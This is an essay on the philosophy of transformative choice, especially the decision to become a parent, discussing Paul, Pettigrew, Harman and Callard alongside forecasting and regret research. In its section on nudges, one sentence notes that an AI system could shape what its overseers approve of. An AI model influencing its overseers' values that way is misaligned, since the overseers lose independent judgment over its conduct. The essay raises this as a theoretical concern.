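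Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that knowing what an experience is like is a matter of degree, and compares imagination with memory. Someone who predicts her second winter in Norway from her first relies on an incomplete reconstruction of the first. If that is good enough to tell her roughly what to expect, an incomplete picture built from related experiences may be good enough too. As Randell reports, Cath makes an exception for radical cases such as gaining a new sense. Memory and imagination still differ, because the woman remembering Norway has been there. Someone who imagines parenthood may picture it perfectly accurately and be unable to tell, except by comparing her picture with what parents say.

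Paul thinks that imagination falls short however hard people try, and she says we should therefore give other people's accounts of their lives more credence than our own imaginations would suggest. This is good advice, and it supports her critics on testimony, because a chooser who can imagine less has more reason to rely on people who know what the experience is like.

The psychologists Zimmerman and Ullman have proposed a model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of how people predict what unfamiliar things will be like. In this model, people place a new thing in a hierarchy of kinds and reason from the closest kinds they know. Someone trying a yellow grape for the first time can judge it by the green and red grapes she has eaten, and someone who has never eaten a grape can use what she knows about other fruit. The less similar the known kinds are, the vaguer the forecast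 has to be. If every grape a person has tried rates between 5 and 8 out of 10, a yellow one will probably fall in that range too, but fruit in general might range from 1 to 9. The model makes it plausible that people can form reasonable expectations about new things, but only measurement can show how accurate those expectations are.

### Choosing without a value for each life

Some people can decide whether to have a child without estimating what parenthood would be like. Krishnamurthy imagines one of the last two members of a dying culture, who feels obliged to keep it alive and would have a child whatever the experience was like. Paul accepts that such a person can choose rationally, but says people do not usually decide to have children this way.

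A less unusual person might be able to rank the two lives without putting a value on either. In his survey of the debate, Villiger summarises an account he published in 2023, in which a person reflects on her past and present desires and consults testimony. Suppose she has wanted a child since her teens, and parents who once felt the same longing tell her that having a child satisfied it. She could reasonably rank parenthood first without knowing how much it would be worth to her. Villiger holds that such a choice can be authentic in Paul's sense as well as rational.

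But a ranking of the two lives is enough only if she is fairly sure of it. If parenthood might be better or worse than her present life, she also needs some idea of how much better or worse, as the bettor did with the sealed boxes.

### When a choice stops being transformative

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may have known what becoming a parent is like, but that in this case having a child was not transformative for her, because earlier experience had already taught her what it was like. The statistician Andrew Gelman had complained about exclusions of this kind in an exchange with Paul, *Transformative experiences* (2015). He mentioned people who already have a child, or who grew up around younger siblings, nieces and nephews, and said the argument seems less universal with each group Paul rules out. Paul agreed that the case is less clear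 for second and third children and said she focuses on the first.

If "transformative" were restricted to experiences that the chooser cannot imagine, this reply would make Paul's thesis true by definition. Anyone who imagined parenthood correctly would not have faced a transformative choice, so no example could count against the thesis. But the definition guarantees only that the chooser does not know what the experience is like, not that she cannot tell how good it would be. The Mystery Closet is still a counterexample to the claim that she cannot tell, however narrowly Paul defines her terms.

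Paul replies to Harman and other critics in *Transformative Choice* (2015), repeating that her conclusion covers only decisions based on what choosers think parenthood would be like for them. Harman had anticipated this reply and argued that such a narrow conclusion is less interesting than it first appears, because it allows people to decide rationally by asking their friends how valuable parenthood has been.

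A strict definition would also leave Paul with few examples. Randell observes that it would cover little more than radical changes, such as gaining a new sense, and cases where people happen to be badly informed. She finds it reasonable to say that people can imagine part of an experience beforehand and still be ignorant enough for it to be a revelation. Someone familiar with an experience can therefore fail to predict how it will change her. Nothing about the doctor's stay in hospital was unexpected, for instance, but he came out with a deeper understanding of his patients and a new appreciation of his colleagues.

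A person can't be sure in advance that her past experience is similar enough to parenthood to teach her what it will be like. Harman could confirm that she had imagined parenthood correctly only after her child was born. A woman whose experience comes from a younger sister and a friend's baby has to estimate how much they have taught her, and therefore whether having a child would be a transformative choice for her.

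### The problem of the right comparison group

Sarah Moss defends Paul without relying on claims about what people can imagine. Moss holds that people can know probabilities only if they can rule out belonging to a group with a different rate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's childbirth example, the rate of miraculous births is 50% overall but 10% without an epidural, so a woman who is undecided about the epidural cannot rule out belonging to the 10% group. This point is also relevant to Mary at the funfair, who assumes without saying so that she does not differ from the other customers.

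The undecided woman can still make an estimate. Suppose that 20% of women decline an epidural. For the overall rate to be 50%, the rate among the others must be 60%, because

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%

If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will decline, and nothing else sets her apart, her own chance of a miraculous birth is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%

Not knowing her group has lowered her estimate only a little.

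Her position is worse if the trait that matters is one that nobody has recorded. She then has only the overall figure and a suspicion that it may not fit her. How much this matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose she values a miraculous birth at 10 and any other at −2, and considers nothing else. If *p* is the probability of a miraculous one, the expected value is

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2

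which is above zero when *p* is more than one in six. At 50% the expected value is 4, and at 10% it is −0.8, so if her true chance could lie anywhere in between, the evidence does not settle her choice. If even the least fortunate group had a 20% chance, the expected value would be positive for everyone, and she would not need to know her group.

Pettigrew's work suggests a more general answer. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, written before Moss published her argument, he set out to reformulate decision theory to meet Paul's challenges. Villiger lists him among the philosophers whose models allow testimony to inform people about their own values. In such a model, a chooser can be unsure how much she will value an outcome, just as she can be unsure about the weather. She needs probabilities that fit her evidence, but she doesn't need to know that no hidden trait makes her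 an exception. If so, prospective parents lack the knowledge Moss identified, but they can choose rationally without it.

Someone who believes that people should act only on what they know will reject this answer, but that standard is hard to live by. A patient deciding whether to have an operation can rarely rule out belonging to some group for whom it works badly, and most of us would still think it reasonable for her to rely on the surgeon's past results.

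### The supply of earlier cases

In *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), Gelman says that a person can decide whether to have children by extrapolating from older people who resemble her and once faced the same decision. Whether this works depends on how many such people there are and how closely they resemble her. The closer the resemblance she requires, the fewer people qualify. Of 10,000 parents in a survey, perhaps 400 share a woman's age, country and line of work, and perhaps six of those also share her history of depression. Those six are the most like her, but they are too few to reveal much about her chances.

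Some choices have many more precedents than others. A woman considering a third child can draw on her memories of the first two, while a woman considering her first has to rely on other parents, but there are millions of them and she probably knows some well. A man blind from birth who is considering an operation to give him sight will find far fewer people to ask, and they may have been younger than he is when they had it, or less used to getting around without sight. The first human to accept the vampires' offer would have had only the vampires to ask.

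## The case that the harder question is whose values count

Someone facing a transformative choice could learn exactly how she would judge each outcome after living with it and still not know what to do. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in her head for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she had not written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, she will know the novel would have met them, and she will wish she had written it. A perfect forecast would only confirm that she will regret either choice. A prospective parent may have the opposite problem, since she might end up glad of either choice.

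One answer is that people should decide by the values they have now. As Villiger notes, standard decision theory works this way, and it treats a transformative choice as just a very uncertain one. Pettigrew's example of Erik makes this answer seem too simple. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of white-knuckle rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it then. A defender of present values can reply that Erik already cares whether he will enjoy himself at ninety, so his present values count against the trip.

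This reply works for tastes, but not so well for deeper values. Pettigrew also describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. Caring about his older self's happiness is not enough to decide whether he should sign, because his present and older selves disagree about how the money should be used. Parfit thought that people's future reasons have authority over what they do now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees only that they sometimes do.

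### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with their friends, and he knew the same might happen to him. His solution treats a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as the chief executive who decides on behalf of them all.

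As in his earlier work, Pettigrew treats the chooser's uncertainty about her future values like uncertainty about the weather, so she can put probabilities on it. She then picks the option *a* with the highest value of

V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × [α₁U₁(*a*, *s*) + α₂U₂(*a*, *s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*a*, *s*)]

Each *s* is one way her life might go, including how her values develop, and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability she now gives it if she chooses *a*. U₁ to Uₙ are the ratings that her past, present and future selves give that life. The α's are the weights she puts on those selves. They add up to 1 and may differ from one *s* to another. She takes the weighted average of the ratings for each possible life, multiplies it by that life's probability, and adds up the results.

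The formula uses the values of many selves but only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that all beliefs aim at the truth, so a future self can't complain if the present self relies on the best evidence available, though she could complain if the present self considered only her present values.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation for her local council. She rates police work 3 and conservation 5. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joins the police she will come to like conformity more and rate police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her rating of it will stay at 5. Pettigrew ignores her past selves here and gives her present self the same weight, α, whichever job she takes. Joining the police is then worth

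3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

which is more than 5 when α is below 5/7. She should join even if her present self counts for twice as much as her future self. A lot depends on the 10, though. Pettigrew's story has police work suiting the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation suits her now. If we change the 10 to 5.5, she should join only if α is below 0.2.

Aneri knows how her values will change, but a prospective parent usually doesn't. Suppose the ratings are as follows, all on one scale:

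| | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Later self | 9 (probability 0.7) or 2 (probability 0.3) | 6 |

On average, her later self would rate having a child at

0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9

If *w* is the weight on her present self, having a child is worth

4*w* + 6.9(1 − *w*) = 6.9 − 2.9*w*

and staying childless is worth 6 whatever *w* is. Having a child is therefore better only if *w* is below 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31. If she weights her two selves equally, she should stay childless, even though she will probably love being a parent.

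Now suppose she learns for certain that she would rate parenthood 9. Having a child is then worth 9 − 5*w*, which is more than 6 if *w* is below 0.6. The forecast almost doubles the highest weight she can give her present self and still choose parenthood, but it does not determine what that weight should be. A forecast of 2 would decide the choice, because both selves would then prefer the childless life.

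Following Parfit, Pettigrew thinks the weights should depend partly on how closely two selves are connected. Selves are more closely connected if they share memories and beliefs, have similar values, or if one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. This explains why Fernando may sign the agreement. His older self gets less weight because his values are so different, and would get still less if those values became more extreme. Otherwise, an older self could always outweigh a generous younger self by being greedy enough.

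But the same rule favours the status quo in the choice about having a child. With *w* at 0.3 throughout, parenthood is worth 6.03 and narrowly wins. The parent who rates it 9 has moved further from the present self's 4 than the parent who rates it 2, so suppose we reduce her weight from 0.7 to 0.6 and leave the other parent's weight alone. Parenthood is then worth

0.7 × (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9) + 0.3 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2) = 5.68

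and she should stay childless. She has discounted her happiest possible future because it would change her most. That seems right for Fernando, who would be ashamed of the man he expects to become, but it is harder to accept for someone who merely can't yet see the appeal of babies.

### Putting two selves on one scale

All these sums work only if a 9 from the later self means the same as a 9 from the present one. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging the Earth's temperature using Celsius readings for one hemisphere and Fahrenheit for the other. The choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose new parents' ratings are all twice as far from 5 as they should be. Correcting for this turns the 9 and the 2 into 7 and 3.5, which average 5.95, so staying childless is now better at every weight.

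The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed a standard way to put numbers on a single self's values. The worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 10. A third outcome's score depends on what chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, would be exactly as good as getting the third for certain. If that chance is 75%, the third outcome scores 7.5. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that this method goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. A mountaineer would not value a perfectly safe Everest in the same way, and Randell thinks many transformative choices are similar. Her objection matters most for people who want the adventure, and the method should still work tolerably well for someone who would happily do without the risk.

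Even if we could measure each self's values well, we would still need a way to compare the two scales. One method treats everyone's worst outcome as equally bad and everyone's best as equally good. Pettigrew points out that a man could then raise the value assigned to his lemon ice cream by imagining ever worse tortures. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position, with that person's preferences, and ranking the results. This would require the prospective parent to take up her future self's point of view, which Paul says she cannot do.

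Pettigrew's own answer relies on comparing differences. Suppose a woman now rates a year abroad 8, a year of illness 3 and parenthood 4. After her child is born, she judges that her rating of parenthood has risen by exactly as much as she used to prefer the year abroad to the year of illness, so it has risen by 5, to 9. One more match of this kind, for an outcome she now rates differently from parenthood, would fix the rest of her new scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. But the person best placed to make them has already changed, and she has to remember accurately how strongly she used to feel. Before the choice, a prospective parent would have to rely on other parents' comparisons.

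R. A. Briggs, who first raised this problem about comparing selves, takes a different approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, but does not put present preferences ahead of future ones. If the woman has a child, her preferences as a parent count, but those she would have had if she had stayed childless do not. This fits the thought that someone who never exists cannot be let down. But which preferences are actual depends on what she chooses, so she cannot simply identify them beforehand. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that future preferences can matter only if some comparison between selves succeeds, but whether any does is still an open question.

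### Is the later self a stranger?

Paul's more basic objection to Pettigrew is that his approach wrongly treats one's future self as a third party. Pettigrew's formula closely resembles those that economists use to combine the preferences of different citizens. When a woman asks whether to become a mother, she wants to know whether to live that life herself. Paul thinks that learning some future person would enjoy it does not answer her question, and that acting on that information would leave her alienated from the life she had chosen.

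The philosopher Rebecca Chan makes a similar point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is in your interest to believe in God because the reward could be eternal happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in every way that matters to him, the happiness would be someone else's, and the appeal to his self-interest fails.

Pettigrew accepts that a person lasts from her fifth birthday to her fiftieth, but he says that she is also made up of selves, much as a university lasts for a century while its members come and go. Someone who dislikes this picture must still decide how much weight to give a later judgment that conflicts with her present one, and the fact that both judgments are hers doesn't settle that. Paul's objection is stronger against Pettigrew's way of choosing the weights. If a later self counts for less the more her values differ from the chooser's, the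 chooser really is treating her most transformed self as a distant acquaintance.

### The nobleman's promise

Parfit's young Russian fears that his inheritance will make him abandon his socialist ideals. He signs a document that will give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind and asks. Suppose that many years later he does ask. She knows how his younger and older selves would each judge the gift, but this doesn't help her decide whether to consent.

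Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and feel that the older man could not release her because he was not the man she had made it to. But if the two are so different, it is unclear what right the young man had to give away the older man's land. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that weaker psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves make past commitments less binding. So the more the husband has changed, the less his younger self's pledge binds him, even if his wife's promise still binds her. The young man's precaution also applies if he later changes his mind for good reasons. This is the danger of lock-in, which means holding people to the values they had at one moment and blocking later changes.

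Knowing why he has changed his mind would help her. Perhaps he says that two neighbours gave their land away, and that moneylenders had taken most of it from the peasants within five years. The young socialist would have wanted to know this, and might have drafted a different document. Or perhaps he says that he has grown fond of the house and that the boys' school is expensive. The young socialist foresaw such reasons and made her promise to ignore them. The middle-aged man could be just as sincere in both cases, and just as certain that keeping the land was right.

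### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) describes a case where this seems sensible. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman is choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema, and she concludes that she should work because she knows she will be glad tomorrow if she does. But a fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl would be making a mistake, even though her forecast is correct and her gladness would not be unreasonable.

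Both of them seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should prefer something now if you can reasonably expect to prefer it later, and to be reasonable in preferring it, as long as you won't by then be worse informed or a worse judge. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs because the truth stays the same, so a better-informed later self is like an expert whose opinion you have seen early. Harman argues that preferences are different because what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. The fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have the child whom the mother loves.

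Harman discusses a case of Parfit's that has the same structure but does not involve love. On Thursday, a patient can choose between a very painful operation on Saturday and a less painful one on Sunday. She sensibly chooses Sunday. But if she woke on Sunday unable to remember whether she had already had the Saturday operation, she would hope that she had, because then the pain would be over. Although she could predict this hope on Thursday with complete confidence, it would give her no reason to choose the more painful operation.

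Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is right. She should work on her paper this evening because it is the better way to spend the time, and she will be glad she did for the same reason. But the evidence loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would result from misleading information or from attachment to someone. It also loses its force if the person would be glad only because she could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have become. This last condition could undermine the evidence in a great many transformative choices. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her habit of challenging authority, but the army would make her respectful and tough, and she would come to value being that way. In her view, this prediction does not show that she should enlist.

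Asking which choice would make a person gladder does not help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she knows she should not have one. But if she did, she would love the child so much that she could not bear the thought of its not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent.

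Pettigrew also rejects reasoning from later gladness, but because he thinks it compares the wrong things. Suppose a cafeteria offers two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, then serves you the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less, then serves you the ice cream. You will wish you were eating ice cream if you choose the first menu, whereas the second will leave you glad you avoided the sorbet. The first is still obviously better, because you will love what you eat instead of hating it. Likewise, Cheragh should ask how highly each later Cheragh would rate the life she actually had, and combine those ratings with her ratings now, rather than count her regrets.

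The mother of four is a problem for this view too. Pettigrew's ratings measure how strongly a person wants something, and love makes people want things very strongly. He discusses Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who is not at risk. Pettigrew and Harman agree that she should wait. Pettigrew reasons that she would end up rating either child equally highly, so her present preference breaks the tie. But suppose that years of worry bound her more tightly to the endangered child, and that she came to rate having that child 10, against 9 for the other. If she now rates conceiving at once 2 and waiting 8, and puts weight *w* on her present self, then conceiving at once is worth 10 − 8*w* and waiting is worth 9 − *w*. By this formula, she should conceive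 now if *w* is below one in seven. The formula adds up ratings regardless of where they came from, which seems to be a mistake here.

### Discovery, attachment and adjustment

A parent who is glad she had a child might explain why in several ways. She might say that she had always wanted to feel needed, and had no idea how completely a baby would satisfy that wish. This is a discovery her earlier self would have been pleased to hear. She might say that she would not swap her son for any other life, which expresses attachment. Or she might say that she never really wanted to be a barrister anyway.

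The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster called preferences like this last one adaptive. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People can come to think less of what they cannot have, often without noticing that this is why. As a rough way to tell adjustment from learning, Elster suggested checking whether the preference survives when the circumstances change back. Suppose a woman moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer it. If she would prefer the country again as soon as she moved back, she is probably just adjusting to wherever she lives. If she would keep missing the city, she has probably learned something about it.

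Many transformative choices do not allow this test. A mother cannot stop being a parent for a year to see whether her old ambitions come back. We can ask people why their values changed, but they may sincerely report a discovery when they have only adjusted. The three kinds of change can also occur together, as when a parent has learned something, fallen in love and forgotten the Bar.

Someone's approval of a choice can be reasonable even when it is weak evidence that the choice was right. Harman thinks a deaf person's gladness at being deaf is entirely reasonable, because deafness may have shaped their character and friendships. Some philosophers have dismissed such gladness as sour grapes, a view that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises. Harman denies only that the gladness shows deafness to be as good as hearing, or that parents should therefore leave a baby's deafness untreated.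 She acknowledges that her own belief that deafness is worse is controversial. Her point about evidence does not depend on that belief, because people who are glad to have become who they are would be just as glad whether or not deafness is worse.

An act can lead someone to approve of it without his discovering anything. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a man who could take a pill that would replace what he cares about and leave more of his desires satisfied. Nobody deceives him, and we can be sure he would be content afterwards. But his contentment would show only that the pill had worked, not that he had failed to notice something about his present wife or work.

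Public policy raises the same problem. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that when governments nudge people towards a choice, they should judge the nudge by the standards of the people nudged. Paul and Sunstein worried that a nudge might pass this test only because it changed people's values and so led them to approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) takes up this worry in *Nudging for changing selves*. It also applies to an AI system that can influence what its overseers approve of.

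Ignoring every approval that an act helped to cause would be too strict. Education changes what people value, and most of us don't discount a graduate's love of poetry because her teachers produced it. So we need an account of how a person can properly come to hold new values.

### Aspiring to values one only partly grasps

Callard's idea of aspiration is such an account. One example in her 2018 book *Aspiration* is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music, which currently mostly sends her to sleep. She cannot be acting on a full appreciation of the music, because then she would not need the class. Nor is she just after an easy credit, since she would feel she had failed if she got a good mark but still did not appreciate the music.

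Callard says that this student has a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet fully grasp. She dimly senses that something in the music is worth hearing, and she knows that her sense of it is inadequate. She also has more ordinary motives, such as wanting to please a teacher she admires, and these keep her going until the music is reason enough. She is trying to become her later self and judges her present efforts by that self's understanding, so she does not have to weigh the two selves' ratings against each other.

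This explains why some later judgments deserve authority. If the student ends up loving Schubert, she will have worked to acquire that love. The fourteen-year-old who expects to be glad is doing no such work. She is relying on an attachment that will arise whether or not she understands what is good about being a mother.

The main objection is that a proleptic reason depends on a value the aspirant cannot yet see, so she cannot tell whether it exists. A recruit to a cult may also start with a vague sense that the members understand something she doesn't. She admires her teachers, does the exercises, blames herself when she feels nothing, and is eventually grateful. Callard can say that the music student comes to appreciate something worth appreciating, while the recruit does not. But then the difference between them is the worth of their goals, which neither woman's later approval can establish.

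Aspiration takes time, which gives it one practical advantage over a leap. After a few weeks of concerts, the student can ask whether she is starting to hear what she hoped to hear, and she can stop going. Her friends can tell her if she is becoming unpleasant. A recruit whose teachers have cut her off from her friends has lost their feedback, and for a woman who has already given birth, feedback comes too late to help her decide whether to become a mother.

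Callard's account also applies only to changes that a person is trying to bring about. The young Russian does not aspire to become a contented landlord. He foresees the change and has asked his wife to resist it, so if the landlord's judgment deserves any authority, that authority must come from something the landlord has learned.

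## How well people's later judgments have been predicted

Psychologists, doctors and survey researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on whether anyone can predict how people will later judge their own lives, but they have measured several different things. A new mother might feel worse from day to day and care less about her career than she used to, yet be certain that having the child was the right decision. A forecaster could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Very few studies have asked people before a transformative choice what they expect to think of it, and then asked them years later what they do think.

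### Feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) describes the usual design. One group predicts how happy they will be after an event such as a football match or a medical diagnosis, another group reports how happy they are after it, and the researchers compare the averages. Forecasters usually expect the event to affect them more than it does. In one experiment from *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022), 42 people predicted how happy they would be if someone accepted an offer they had made. On average they predicted 7.05 but reported 6.35 when it happened.

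Part of this error may come from the way researchers ask their questions. The psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people predict their reactions to an event quite accurately, but that many studies compare those predictions with how people feel in general. A fan who imagines her team losing thinks about the match, but when a researcher asks a week later how happy she is, she thinks about her whole week. Researchers have also tended to look for mistakes. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024), 66% of the articles in two large reviews focused on inaccuracy, yet some studies find that people underestimate their feelings or predict them correctly.

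In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults in eastern Australia to predict each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and then sent them nine short surveys during that day. People overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. Those who generally predicted 10 points more positive feeling than others experienced about 8 points more. But when someone predicted a day 10 points better than their own average, it turned out less than 3 points better. People seem to know their usual mood well but have a rougher idea of which days will be good.

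The participants also made one forecast of how they would feel over the whole week. It predicted the average of their moment-to-moment ratings, but not how they said at the end of the week that they had felt. Moeck and colleagues suggest this may be because only 157 people gave the end-of-week rating. Still, someone might correctly forecast how her life will feel as she lives it but not how she will judge it when she looks back. Predictions about shorter tasks have been more accurate. In *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?* (2020), people's predictions of how good they would feel while studying correlated at 0.72 with how good they did feel, where 1 would be a perfect match.

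None of these everyday events is transformative. Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's claim more directly by sorting the studies in Levine's review into those about transformative experiences (four studies, 926 participants) and those about ordinary ones (44 studies, 4,104 participants). The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken, because people are no worse at imagining transformative experiences than at imagining others.

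This evidence is limited because it comes from only four studies. The statistical test treats the 926 people as the sample, but a single unusual study could have changed the result. The studies also measured happiness, which is narrower than what Paul means by subjective value, and they compared group averages. If half of new parents were much happier than they had expected and the other half were less happy by the same amount, the average forecast would be accurate even though every parent had been wrong. The result is better evidence against the simpler idea that forecasts of happiness become useless when an experience is new and life-changing.

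### Personality, tastes and values

A person could predict her happiness well and still fail to foresee what she will care about. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages make this mistake. They recruited more than 19,000 adults, mostly women and mostly through the website of a television show. Some participants described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for instance, the predictions of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds.

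In studies of personality, values and preferences, people expected less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered from the past ten. The personality study had 7,519 participants. In the values study, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security, success and hedonism. In the preferences study, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite food, music, hobby and type of holiday. A smaller experiment asked 170 people about concerts. Jarrett (2013) reports in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that people would pay 61% more to see their current favourite band in ten years than others would pay now to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

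The older people may have misremembered how much they had changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed. The equivalent figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. So people seem to have remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. Jarrett objects that the two surveys used different questionnaires, and that there was no such check for values.

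He also points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates her extraversion as 4 out of 7 and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her best single guess is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4

so the researchers record that she expects no change. But whichever way it goes, she will report a change of 1 when she is ten years older. She will look as if she had an illusion, although she judged the odds perfectly. The question about best friends has the same flaw. Someone who sees a 40% chance of having a different best friend in ten years should answer "the same". If a hundred people answer that way for that reason, and forty of them later have new best friends, nobody has made a mistake.

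Quoidbach and colleagues partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which people can answer without specifying a direction of change, and found the same gap. But the gap isn't universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019), British participants expected their values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

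Better data on actual change now exist for personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90, then compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans thought personality changes less than almost any other characteristic, but in the surveys personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. They were asked about the population, so they may have known things about their own futures that their answers didn't reflect.

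People make the opposite mistake about life satisfaction, expecting more change than occurs. *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction*, by Lachman, Röcke and colleagues, reports a survey of 3,793 adults questioned twice, eight to ten years apart. Young people expected their lives to get better and older people expected theirs to get worse, but on average satisfaction hardly changed. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of the same national survey and found that most people either predicted their satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues disputed this reading, and Busseri and Harris (2020) defended it in a reply. They disagree partly about whether to look at average trends or at each person's own change.

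People tend to underestimate how much they will change as people and overestimate how much their satisfaction will change. For transformative choices, direct evidence on how well people predict their own values is missing. Quoidbach and colleagues compared one group's predictions with another group's memories, and did not follow individuals to see whether their predictions about their own values came true.

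### After a first child

Surveys that question the same people year after year show a fairly regular pattern around a first birth. In *Happiness: Before and After the Kids* (2014), the demographers Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis found in British and German data that happiness rises in the years around the birth and then falls back to its earlier level. People who were older or better educated when they had their first child gained more. A forecaster could use this pattern to predict happiness, but would learn little from it about values. A woman might give her life the same rating when it revolves around a four-year-old as she did when it revolved around concerts and travel, yet at neither time want to swap it for the other.

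Regret is closer to a judgment of the choice to have children. The psychologist Konrad Piotrowski (2021) estimated from two Polish surveys that about 14% and 11% of parents regretted having children. Single parents and parents with money problems were more likely to regret it. But Piotrowski surveyed people who were already parents, so some of the money problems may have started after the birth. A prospective parent can infer from such figures that regret is uncommon but not rare, though they don't measure how well anyone could have predicted which parents would regret it.

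The Turnaway Study, which followed American women who had sought an abortion, comes closer to a before-and-after record of people's judgments. Corinne Rocca and colleagues (2021) reported on women whom clinics had turned away because their pregnancies were too advanced. The share who still wished they could have had the abortion fell from 65% a week later to 4% after five years. The great majority of women who had obtained an abortion continued to say it had been the right decision for them.

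Many of these women already had children, and those whom the clinics turned away had not chosen to give birth, so this is not a study of choosing a first child. But it shows that a group's later judgments can differ greatly from its present ones and still follow a pattern that others could use to predict them. The findings also fit Paul and Sunstein's point that people can end up content with either outcome. Harman's warning about attachment applies too, because a woman who no longer wishes she had ended a pregnancy may simply love her child, and need not think that the clinic was right to refuse her.

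### Patients' wishes and their relatives' guesses

Doctors often need to know whether a patient who can no longer speak would want treatment to keep her alive. Some patients have written down their wishes in advance, but they may have changed their minds since. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 70% of preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. A systematic review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) also found that most such preferences were stable. They were more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness, perhaps because preferences settle once people know what being ill is like, or because the seriously ill patients had less time to change their minds between interviews.

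These studies measure preferences about treatment, usually in imagined situations. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma whether she still agrees with her earlier choice. Roughly 30% of preferences changed, but those changes may have been predictable. Someone who knew that a patient's pain was about to get worse, for example, might have foreseen that she would change her mind.

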